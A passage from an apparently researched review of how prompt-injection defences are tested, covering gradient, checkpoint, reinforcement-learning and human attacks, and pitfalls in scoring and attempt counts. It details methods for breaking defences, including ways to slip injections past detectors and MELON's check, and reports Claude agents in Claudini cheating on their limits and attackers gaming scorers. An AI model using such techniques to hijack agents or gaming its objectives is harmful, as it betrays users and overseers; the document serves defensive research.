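The fixed attack set succeeded in one case and the gradient search in 98, against the same model and with the same order in the same data. This is probably the clearest illustration of how far a fixed attack set can overestimate robustness, because almost nothing else differs between the two tests. The defence still protected about half of the cases, whereas GCG succeeded in nearly all of them on the undefended model. Chen and colleagues write that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and that prompt injection "is not solved".

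SecAlign's figure also rose, from about 0% in the original tests to 28.8% and 53.8% here. The two sets of tests used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but later experiments suggest that GCG results depend heavily on how one runs the attack.

### Steering attention to the injected order

To find out why GCG had so much trouble with SecAlign, Pandya and colleagues compared the usual search with one that ignores the gradient and draws its candidates at random. Both searches measured the true loss of 512 candidates per step and kept the best, and both ran for 500 steps from the same random starting text. Over 50 cases, the two searches did about equally well. In single runs, one or the other often did much better, but the differences shrank when the researchers averaged several runs with different starting texts.

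We would expect this result if the defence masked the gradient, since GCG uses the gradient only to produce a better shortlist. But the comparison doesn't prove that SecAlign's training caused it. The linear estimate behind the shortlist is rough on any model, and only the same comparison on an undefended model could show that the defence made the estimate worse.

Pandya and colleagues responded with a different loss. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads (there are often more than a thousand) spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. If J is the set of tokens in the injected order and A_h(j) is the weight that head h gives to token j, their loss is

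Σ_h w_h · (1 − Σ_(j in J) A_h(j))

The factor w_h measures how strongly the probability of the target sentence responds to changes in a given attention head. The researchers set it to zero for the least sensitive 75% of heads. A head that gives 10% of its attention weight to the injected order adds 0.9 times w_h to the loss, and one that gives it 60% adds 0.4 times w_h. The loss reaches zero when every head with a nonzero w_h attends only to the order. The reasoning is that a model would follow a harmless order if its prompt contained nothing else.

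Their attack, ASTRA, uses the attention loss for its first 350 steps and the ordinary loss for the last 150. The attention loss therefore mainly supplies a better starting text for GCG. The table compares the two attacks on models trained with SecAlign, where both use the same number of steps and candidates. The figures are percentages of 40 cases, so each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

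| Optimised tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 32.5 | 75 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 35 | 45 | 72.5 | 70 | 82.5 |

GCG itself now broke SecAlign in 12.5% to 70% of cases. Pandya and colleagues conclude that a test should report how success grows with the length of the text, because an attacker who writes a web page or an email has room for a long one. This seems right, but in their table both the number of tokens and their position change. All 20 tokens in the first row come after the injected order, while the extra tokens in the other rows come before it. On Llama-3-8B, the first five extra tokens raised ASTRA's success from 20% to 57.5%, and the next five barely changed it. The position of the tokens may therefore matter more than their number.

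Against StruQ, GCG with 20 tokens succeeded in 28 of 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of 40 on Llama. ASTRA then succeeded in 10 of the 12 remaining cases on Mistral and 8 of the 17 on Llama, bringing the combined success rates to 95% and 77.5%.

ASTRA needs access to the model's attention weights, and it took about twice as long as GCG for the same number of runs. Like Zhan and colleagues, the researchers assumed that the attacker knows the full prompt, and they optimised a new text for every case. They say this assumption is often unrealistic, but they made it because the developers of SecAlign and StruQ had done so too.

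### Using the defence's own training history

Because the starting text matters so much, a reliable way to find a good one would be useful. GCG usually starts with a row of exclamation marks, which is about as far from a working attack as any other meaningless string. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) found better starting texts in the defence's own training.

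Fine-tuning changes a model's weights gradually, from the undefended θ_0 to the finished θ_C, and developers normally save checkpoints along the way. An early checkpoint is nearly as vulnerable as the undefended model, so a search easily finds a text that works on it. The next checkpoint has very similar weights, and a text that works on it is likely to be similar to the previous one. Yang and colleagues therefore start each search from the text that succeeded on the previous checkpoint, until they reach the finished model. They use GCG for the search and call the method Checkpoint-GCG.

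They tested Checkpoint-GCG on StruQ and SecAlign with three base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It reached success rates of up to 100% on StruQ and up to 96% on SecAlign, where ordinary GCG had stayed close to zero. These are the highest figures across the three models, so the averages may be lower. The idea also works with another search method, BEAST, whose success rate rose from 0% to 80% when used in the same way.

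These success rates show that attacks exist, but not how often an outsider would succeed, because no outsider has the developer's checkpoints. The final text works on the finished model, and would work equally well for someone who had found it by luck. A success rate of 0% with ordinary GCG and 96% with checkpoints therefore means that effective texts existed and the ordinary search missed them.

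Yang and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could get similar results. If a company releases a model both with and without the defence, anyone can mix the two sets of weights:

θ_λ = (1 − λ) · θ_0 + λ · θ_C

Moving λ from 0 to 1 gives a series of models that can stand in for the missing checkpoints, and the researchers found that an attacker could use them this way. The weights of Meta-SecAlign and the Llama models it came from are public. Chen and colleagues recommend such a mixture to users who want to give up some security for usefulness. In their tests, the average success rate of attacks fell steadily as the mixture moved towards the defended model, which is the gradual path the attack needs.

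Yang and colleagues also searched for universal strings, and report that strings optimised on a surrogate model transferred to a separately released model with an updated version of SecAlign. An attacker using such a string needs neither the checkpoints nor the weights of the target model. Other researchers, including Nasr and colleagues in a study of twelve defences, have since broken these defences without checkpoints.

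### Search algorithms that AI agents wrote

People designed the search methods in these tests until *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to do it. The researchers gave an agent, mostly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 existing attack methods, and asked it to write a better one, test it, and continue from there. The agent worked only on the search algorithm and never wrote an injected text itself.

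In the main experiment, the agent had to find 15 tokens that made a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, with no other text in the prompt. The targets were random so that the agent couldn't exploit the meaning of a particular sentence and had to improve the optimisation itself. The task did not involve prompt injection, and none of the models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B) had a defence against it.

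The researchers then tested the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B with 50 requests and a 20-token string, again using "Hacked" as the target. For comparison, they used a standard program to tune the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The best tuned method succeeded on 82% of the requests. The best algorithm from Claude succeeded on all of them, as did one from another agent, Kimi K2.6. On the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, with a tenth of the computation, the two agents' algorithms reached 84% and 92%.

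With 50 successes in 50 cases, the true success rate could still be a few points below 100%, but it's clearly far above the 47.1% Chen and colleagues measured with GCG on the same model. More computation is unlikely to explain the difference. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter and token, one forward pass of a 70B model on a 100-token prompt takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations. The budget of 10^18 operations therefore allows roughly 70,000 forward passes, whereas the GCG test allowed up to 256,000 candidates per case. The GCG test also used a single starting text and no restarts, so the 53% of cases counted as safe were those in which a single GCG run had failed.

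In *Claudini*, only the algorithm carried over from small undefended models to a large defended one, Meta-SecAlign. It still needed that model's gradients and had to produce a new string for each of the 50 requests. The result is very good evidence that somebody with the weights can break this defence for almost any given prompt. It is not evidence that one text transfers between models or works on many requests, and it does not give the sender of the email a text to paste into a message.

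The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse when the researchers gave them only GCG to start from. Claude's best algorithm builds on a method that treats tokens as continuous values and gradually forces them towards real ones. Zou and colleagues had found in 2023 that the continuous methods of the time produced none of their 100 target strings, which could easily have led researchers to dismiss the whole approach. Researchers who tested defences only with GCG were in effect assuming that nothing else worked better.

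The agents also cheated when they ran out of ideas. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, Claude began to lengthen the string beyond the limit and search for favourable random seeds, which lowered the training loss but didn't help on new targets. The researchers nevertheless argue that this automated research should become the minimum test for any new defence. A developer needs little more than computation to run it, and it doesn't depend on a skilled attacker taking an interest in the defence.

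### Losses that overlook successful attacks

Even a perfect search finds only texts with a low loss, and some effective texts may have a high loss, because most real goals can be achieved by many replies other than the target sentence. Nearly all the tests of StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign described here avoid this problem, because the target is "Hacked" and the attack succeeds if the reply begins with that word.

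In Zhan and colleagues' test of a Vicuna agent, the target sentence stated that the agent will use a certain tool. The fluent strings that got past the perplexity filter produced this exact sentence less often than any of the other adapted strings, yet the attack succeeded in 76% of cases. In many replies, the agent first said that it *needs* to use the tool, and then used it. The search was lucky in this case. On a defended model, training may have made the target sentence extremely improbable while leaving other wordings with the same effect possible. A search for the target sentence could then fail even though an attack exists.

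Suppose the sender's target sentence has a probability of 1%, and two other openings that would deliver his false warning equally well have probabilities of 20% and 30%. The total chance of a false warning is then 51%. A replacement in the injected text raises the target sentence to 5% and lowers the other two openings to 10% each. The loss falls from 4.6 to 3.0, so the search accepts the replacement, even though the chance of a false warning drops to 25%.

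Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replace the target sentence with an objective that depends on what the model actually writes. The attacker maximises the expected reward

E_y [ R(y) ], with y drawn from P(y | I, D, S)

where R(y) is a score for the complete reply y, for instance 1 if it contains the false warning and 0 if it doesn't. One can't differentiate the score itself, but REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, gives the gradient of the average:

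E_y [ R(y) · ∇ log P(y | I, D, S) ]

In practice, the attacker samples replies, scores them, and uses the gradient to make the high-scoring ones more likely. In the example, the expected reward falls from 0.51 to 0.25, so an attacker using this objective would reject the replacement. The target also changes with the defended model, because it consists of the successful replies that model tends to produce.

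The method is weakest against strong defences, because if none of the sampled replies contains the warning, every score is zero and so is the estimated gradient. The attacker then needs another way to get a first success, such as optimising for a conventional target sentence. The method also depends on the scorer, and may produce replies that score highly without fooling any user.

A loss can also cover too little of the attack. Zhan and colleagues optimised their strings only for the agent's first action after it reads the injected text. On the Vicuna agent, adapted attacks that needed one harmful action succeeded in 90% of cases, averaged over the defences. In the theft cases, the agent looked up the private data 90% of the time but sent it in only 75% of those cases, so the whole theft succeeded in 68%. Without any defence or optimised string, the agent had completed the sending step 81%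 of the time. Fine-tuning the Vicuna agent against attacks looked better than the other defences partly because the strings usually produced the target sentence, but many of the thefts then failed at the sending step, which the loss did not include.

An expected reward could measure whether the whole theft succeeds if R were 1 only when the data reach the attacker. But each sample would then require a complete run of the agent, including the replies of its tools, so a search that needs tens of thousands of samples would take far more computation.

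## Tests of defences by trained attackers, automated search and people

GCG changes an injected text one token at a time, whereas a person whose attack has failed is more likely to try another pretext. The sender of the email could present his warning as a notice from the user's IT department, or as a step that the assistant must complete before it can summarise anything. Researchers have therefore also tested defences with large groups of people, and with language models that invent and revise such pretexts. Most of the resulting attacks are readable sentences, so a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject them. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, but he does need to make many attempts and see the results.

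### Improving an attack without a gradient

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes all these attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes some texts, scores them, selects the best and uses them to propose new ones. The attacks differ in where the attacker stores what he has learned.

In reinforcement learning, he stores it in the weights of an attacking model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of texts for the same task and each text gets a reward r, for example 1 if the assistant shows the false warning and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage of a text is

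A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight texts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of 1.73 and the six failures −0.58, so training makes texts like the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group. REINFORCE has the same weakness against strong defences.

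Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, deal with this problem in an attack called AutoInject. A second language model compares each new text with the best one so far and estimates the probability that the new one would work better. The reward is then

R = α · r_attack + β · r_task + γ · r_comparison

where r_task measures whether the agent also finishes the user's task (the attacker can leave this term out). Two failed texts can now get different rewards. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded in 36.6% of cases. Without the comparison it succeeded in 25.0%, and without any training of the attacking model in 19.4%.

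An automated search keeps a pool of earlier attempts and does not train the attacking model. In the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues, a language model receives some of these attempts, with their scores and a description of what happened, and writes eight revisions. The search keeps the best text for each combination of length and diversity, so that versions of one idea don't fill the pool. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) instead develops several lines of revision and abandons the unpromising ones.

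Some of these attacks use information beyond the target's replies. Against the trained defence StruQ, Nasr and colleagues rewarded texts for raising the probability of the target sentence, and against detectors they gave the search the detector's confidence score. An outsider could get these signals only by running their own system with the same defence.

### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were designed to stop jailbreaks. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers.

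| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks in the prompt which text to trust | Search | over 95 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Search | over 95 |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore orders in data | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the safe reply | Search | 96 |
| Protect AI | Detector | Search | over 90 |
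| PromptGuard | Detector | Search | over 90 |
| Model Armor | Detector | Search | over 90 |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Search | 76 to 95 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data distracts a model from a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | over 80 |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. The tests also used different benchmarks and base models, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

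These defences had let through far fewer attacks from fixed sets. Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, and Meta-SecAlign let through 2%. One text that succeeded against sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as a validation procedure that had to be completed before the user's request. Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which does not help if the agent thinks the attacker's actions are part of that request.

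MELON was easier to defeat when the attacking model had a description of how it works. This defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again, since the user's request can't have caused them. The search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacking model had no description of MELON. Once it had one, it began to write texts that cancel their own order when the task is to summarise a file, and the success rate rose to 95%.

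Automated attackers can also get high scores in ways that don't test the defence. Against StruQ, the trained attacker learned to repeat the target words many times, which made the model more likely to echo them. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

They also consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because the space of possible texts is vast and discrete, and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text instead. But their experiments hardly test this judgement. They ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded in 96% of cases, almost as often as reinforcement learning. RPO is a jailbreak defence, so the study contains no gradient result for prompt injection.

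Chen, Zhang and Tramèr provide a more relevant comparison by testing agents without a defence. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of cases, a genetic search in 40.0% and AutoInject in 42.5%. On Gemma3-4B, the rates were 20.2%, 35.0% and 35.0%. They took the GCG figures from an earlier thesis and wrote their own version of the genetic search because Nasr and colleagues had not released theirs. They suggest that GCG does poorly because it makes the model more likely to begin its response compliantly, whereas the attack succeeds only if the agent issues a particular tool call with the right details. If so, GCG's low success rate is partly due to the choice of target sentence.

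### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, with various models and defences. Participants wrote text for the agent to find in a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Successful attacks earned more points if they used fewer tokens.

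The participants defeated every challenge. They found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These are counts, not rates, so they don't show that Spotlighting is the weakest of the three.

On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in 100%. This comparison favours the participants, because they were credited with a challenge if any one of them succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how one person would compare with one search. The best attack a crowd finds is still relevant to the risk, however, because a real attacker can copy someone else's idea. Nasr and colleagues also cite earlier public competitions, including a large one on AI agents in 2025, to support their view that experts routinely do better than automated attacks.

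### Transfer between tasks and models

Attackers tailored most of these attacks to one case and got feedback after every attempt. The sender of the email gets no feedback from the user's assistant, so he needs a text that already works elsewhere, or a model that can write one.

RL-Hammer trains an attacking model on a set of tasks and then uses it to write new texts for other tasks. This universality differs from that of Liu, Yu and colleagues because the attacker reuses the model, and the text can change with each task. To get enough successes early in training, RL-Hammer adds a weaker model to the target environment. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr consider this step unrealistic for an outside attacker.

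They compared RL-Hammer with AutoInject by training both on GPT-5-nano and testing the results on other models. RL-Hammer trained on 114 banking tasks with 3,900 queries. For AutoInject, they reused texts from the five banking tasks on which it had worked best, with at most 260 queries for each. One test used the same attacker's order with 16 banking requests. The other used eight new combinations of user task and attacker's order from all four parts of AgentDojo. The table gives success rates in per cent.

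| Target model | Same order, AutoInject | Same order, RL-Hammer | New combinations, AutoInject | New combinations, RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 22.9 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | – | 10.0 | 25.0 |

AutoInject did better than RL-Hammer on every model except GPT-5-nano, the one that both methods had trained on. On that model, RL-Hammer succeeded in two of the eight combinations, both banking tasks of the kind it had trained on. With so few cases, only the larger differences are informative.

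Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same source texts worked in 1.7% of cases in one test and 55.8% in the other, so success on a new model seems to depend a lot on the task. In the second test, the agent completed the user's task in only 6.7% of cases, compared with 50.0% without an attack, so a user might notice that something had gone wrong.

One odd word kept appearing in AutoInject's texts. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, texts containing it succeeded on up to 70 of AgentDojo's 949 combinations of user task and attacker's instruction. This is some evidence of a universal text on a commercial model, but much weaker than the evidence from gradient searches on Llama-2. All the target models here are also small or old by now.

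### A ranking that depends on the attacker

A comparison in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) shows that fixed attack sets can mislead developers choosing between two defences, because the sets can overestimate one defence more than the other.

They trained five reasoning models to behave the same with and without an injection in the data, in two ways. Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT) teaches the model to reproduce the reply it gave to the clean prompt. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) ignores the reply and brings the model's internal activations just before it starts writing close to their values on the clean prompt. In symbols, ACT minimises the sum of

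‖h(p_injected) − h₀(p_clean)‖²

over all layers and a few token positions, where h₀ is the original model and h the one in training.

On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT resisted fixed attacks better than ACT but did worse against a trained attacker. On one benchmark, 4.4% of fixed attacks succeeded against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. On another, where BCT had also done better against fixed attacks, Shah and colleagues used GRPO to train an attacking model against each defended model. These trained attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

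ACT was not better on every model. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted the trained attacker better, though the model with BCT lost much of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither defence worked against the attacker.

### Training on stronger attacks

According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and experience with image classifiers suggests that developers should search for new attacks throughout training. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SecPO*. For each of 19,157 training examples, an attacking language model made up to 240 attempts, or up to about 4.6 million in total, to find an injection that worked on the current version of the target model. The target then trained on the best injection found for each example. Training an 8B Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors.

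They also changed the loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss keeps the trained model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the prompt with the injection, where the undefended model tends to obey the attacker. SecPO compares it with the undefended model's behaviour on the clean prompt x₀ instead:

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x₀)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x₀)] )

As before, x is the prompt with the injection, y_w the correct reply and y_l the one the attacker wants. The loss changes only by replacing x with x₀ in the two denominators. Each example still pushes the model in the same direction, but examples in which the injection strongly misled the undefended model now have more influence. For example, an injection might make the attacker's reply a million times more probable relative to the correct one than it was on the clean prompt. With β = 0.1, this example starts training with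 about 1.6 times the influence it would have under the old loss, and later has up to 4 times as much.

Chen, Peng and colleagues then reused the injections from the Llama model to train Qwen3.6-27B, and compared it with a version trained by Meta-SecAlign's method. They tested both versions with the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues, allowing up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases (ASR@800).

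| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, search (ASR@800) | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| DTaP, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |

Meta-SecAlign stops more than nine in ten of the attacks that work on the undefended model according to the first row, but almost none according to the second. It still makes attacks more expensive. A successful attack cost $5.92 on average, compared with $0.88 on the undefended model, and SecPO raised the average to $34.90.

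SecPO's 8.8% attack success rate is 7 cases out of 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 17.2%. In the same test, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 9 cases (11.3%), so the results don't show that either model is more resistant. The SecPO model also completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended model, so its low attack success rate didn't come from refusing tasks.

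DTaP, in the last row, is a collection of 1,838 cases with stronger ready-made injections. It exposed Meta-SecAlign's weakness without any search, so a fixed attack set can be informative if its attacks are strong enough, at least until developers start to train against them.

On 1,024 instruction-following cases with Qwen3.6-27B, the search succeeded in 93.7% of cases against Meta-SecAlign. Training on the stronger attacks with the old loss lowered the success rate to 60.9%, and also using the new loss lowered it to 13.3%.

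The developers ran these tests themselves, and the search that produced the training attacks resembles two of the three test attacks. But the third, PISmith, is quite different and trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against the new model, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

The attacks that still succeeded mostly presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task, much like the text that worked against sandwiching. In 75 of 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed the attack.

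### When more attacks give a weaker defence

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether collecting as many successful attacks as possible produces good training material for defences. They ran two attacks, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 combinations of user task and attacker's order, and kept every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection, both by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning on correct actions.

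On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.8% of the training cases and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and collected 4,282. On Llama-3.1-8B the counts were much closer, with 1,783 injections for PISmith and 1,671 for RL-Hammer.

He and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that neither collection contained: one fixed attack, TAP and a genetic search. The table shows how many of the 40 cases the most successful of the three attacks succeeded in against each model.

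| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of them by just one or two cases. Even a difference of 11 against 19 is inconclusive, because two equally vulnerable models would differ that much in roughly one test in ten. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't reliably help, but weak evidence that it does harm. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* reports that the researchers chose these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the rates overstate how often an average task would fail.

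He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept rewording a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete. RL-Hammer can reward variety in wording, but its developers had noticed that the attacking model could earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure how varied the attack methods were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection misleads the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a limited set of basic strategies. Another model graded from 0 to 1 how well these strategies explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first tenth or fifth of training. Nobody has yet compared these grades with human judgement.

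They then built their own attacker, which earns extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy not yet in the set. It reached a score of about 0.60 on the same model. The defence was strongest with this attacker's collections in all four setups, losing between 1 and 8 of the 40 cases. These collections were also the largest, so size by itself can't have been the problem. Greater variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, though the collections differ in other ways too.

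The full PIPETTE method also changes the defended model's training. Against three models defended this way, TAP and the genetic search succeeded in 0% to 10% of the 40 cases. The model that wrote these attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a more capable one might succeed more often.

### Is a gradient test enough?

A defence that passes a test with GCG still needs testing with stronger attacks. The appendix of *SecPO* contains some of the most direct evidence for this. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran GCG and the other attacks on two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Both were trained on strong attacks, one with the old loss and the other with SecPO's loss. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

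| Attack | Old loss | SecPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.7 | 5.8 |
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 29.2 | 12.3 |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 31.9 | 12.2 |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 23.5 | 7.0 |

Each of the other attacks broke the model with the old loss in about a quarter to a third of cases, but the model would look fairly safe to someone who tested it only with GCG. Testing with GCG also reveals little of the difference between the two losses. The comparison is rough because the GCG figures may come from other test cases, but GCG had full access to the weights and still succeeded least often.

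This is a criticism of GCG more than of gradients. The algorithms in *Claudini* also use gradients, and the best of them broke Meta-SecAlign-70B on every request. No defence described here has passed a test of that strength. Chen, Peng and colleagues leave gradient attacks out of their main tests because, they argue, a perplexity filter can easily stop unreadable text. That reason is weak, because nearly all of Zhan and colleagues' adapted strings got past such a filter.

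An attack that uses readable text can also be too weak to test a defence properly. AutoInject, by Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, succeeded in 21.9% of cases against Meta-SecAlign-70B, apparently 7 out of 32, while the genetic search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% against the same defence. A developer who ran only AutoInject could report that almost four in five attacks fail. The AutoInject test used particularly hard tasks, a limit of 260 queries and an attacking model with 1.5 billion parameters. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker and showed it the target's replies.

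## Studies of the measurement: scoring, number of attempts and assumed access

Even with equally strong attackers, the same defence can get very different scores depending on how researchers judge whether an attack succeeded, how many attempts they allow, and what they assume the attacker knows.

### When the scorer misreads a reply

A rule that searches replies for the attacker's address also counts as successful attacks those that quote the address to warn the user, which makes the assistant look less robust than it is. Liu, Yu and colleagues use such a rule for their semi-dynamic and dynamic objectives. Their second check, in which GPT-4 judges whether the reply is relevant to the user's request, probably wouldn't catch the mistake, because a summary that includes a security warning is still relevant.

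In SEP, a benchmark of instruction-following tasks, each injected order comes with a word that should appear in the reply only if the model obeys. Chen, Peng and colleagues read 1,024 replies and found that the official keyword rule had counted 67 failed attacks as successes, often because it found the word inside another one, such as "cat" in "indicate". They also put each reply to three language models, three times each, and counted a success only if all nine answers confirmed it. This stricter rule could miss real successes, but it made no mistakes on the replies they read.

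Exact matching tends to overstate robustness because it counts a successful static attack as a failure if there is a harmless addition such as "Best regards".

For agents, researchers sometimes report how often the reply begins with the target sentence, which can overstate or understate how well an agent resists attack. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, this measure would overstate the protection from the perplexity filter, because the attack succeeded more often than the agent produced the sentence, which it did in only 62% of cases even counting close variants. It would understate the resistance of the fine-tuned Vicuna agent, because many thefts failed after the sentence had appeared.

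A model judge can accept different wordings, but it makes errors of its own. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) present a common platform for testing defences, where a small model, Qwen3-4B, decides whether each reply completes the attacker's task. They inspected 100 random samples and found the judge 98% accurate. The judge also reported successes when there was no attack, because some of the attacker's tasks overlap with the user's. This happened in about 1% of cases on average, and in 13% for one combination of defence and dataset. Such errors make robustness look slightly too low. A bigger worry is that their automated search for attacks uses the same judge and stops at the first reply it accepts. The search therefore favours replies that fool the judge, and accuracy on random samples doesn't show how common these are.

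Some replies are neither a success nor a proper failure. Suppose 100 attacks produce 30 successes, 30 ordinary replies and 40 endless repetitions. The ASR is 30% over all cases but 50% over the 60 valid ones. Zhan and colleagues report the rate over all cases by default, since they don't want to credit an attack for breaking the agent. However, this rate makes a defence look robust if the defence mainly stops the agent from working, as the sandwich defence partly did on Vicuna. The rate over valid cases can also mislead, because those cases may be easier or harder to attack than the rest.

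### One attempt or 800

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a defence stops 99 of 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 800 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99^800, or about 99.97%, of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some cases are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on one email in ten and never on the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 1% of the time on average, but 800 attempts on each email succeed on only 10% of the emails. So a defence with an ASR@1 of 1% may have an ASR@800 anywhere between 1% and nearly 100%.

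The attempts on one case also depend on each other. If the model ignores a fake notice from the IT department, it will probably ignore the same notice in slightly different words, so 800 similar attempts may achieve little more than a few. But a search that learns from its failures can improve, and its last attempts may be far more effective than its first. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, SecPO's ASR@800 of 8.8% would mean that each had about a 1 in 8,700 chance of success. We can't assume this, because the search kept revising its texts.

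The number k also excludes attempts made before the test. Against the Llama model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method, PISmith reached an ASR@10 of 95.1%, while the genetic search reached an ASR@800 of 89.1%. But Chen, Peng and colleagues first trained PISmith on 100 examples for 10 rounds, with 15 attempts per example in each round, which makes about 15,000 attempts on the model before the ten that count. An attacker who plans to write thousands of injections might accept these extra attempts, but the genetic search could require fewer in total for a single email.

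Scoring errors accumulate in the same way. The 67 false successes in 1,024 replies are about 6.5%. If each failed attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of being scored as a success, ten failed attempts would produce at least one false success about half the time. A keyword rule that barely distorts ASR@1 can therefore make ASR@800 almost meaningless.

If the sender writes one warning and sends it to 10,000 people who use similar assistants, an ASR@1 of 1% means that about 100 of them will see it. Sending it to more people produces more victims but doesn't give him 800 attempts on any one person. ASR@800 estimates how often a persistent attacker with feedback could find at least one text that works for a particular case, so it understates robustness against someone who can't test texts first. An attacker might get that feedback by testing on his own account and then send only the successful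 text. ASR@1 overstates robustness against an attacker who can rehearse this way, although the text he sends may still fail, since a model can reply differently to the same prompt and the user's request may differ from the one he tested.

### The dispute over white-box tests

Zhan and colleagues treat an adaptive attack as one designed after the developer has fully disclosed the defence. Assuming such disclosure is standard in computer security, where a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Developers can't be sure of keeping a model's weights secret, and the weights of open models such as Meta-SecAlign are public from the start. A white-box search may also reveal a weakness that an outsider would find later by luck or persistence.

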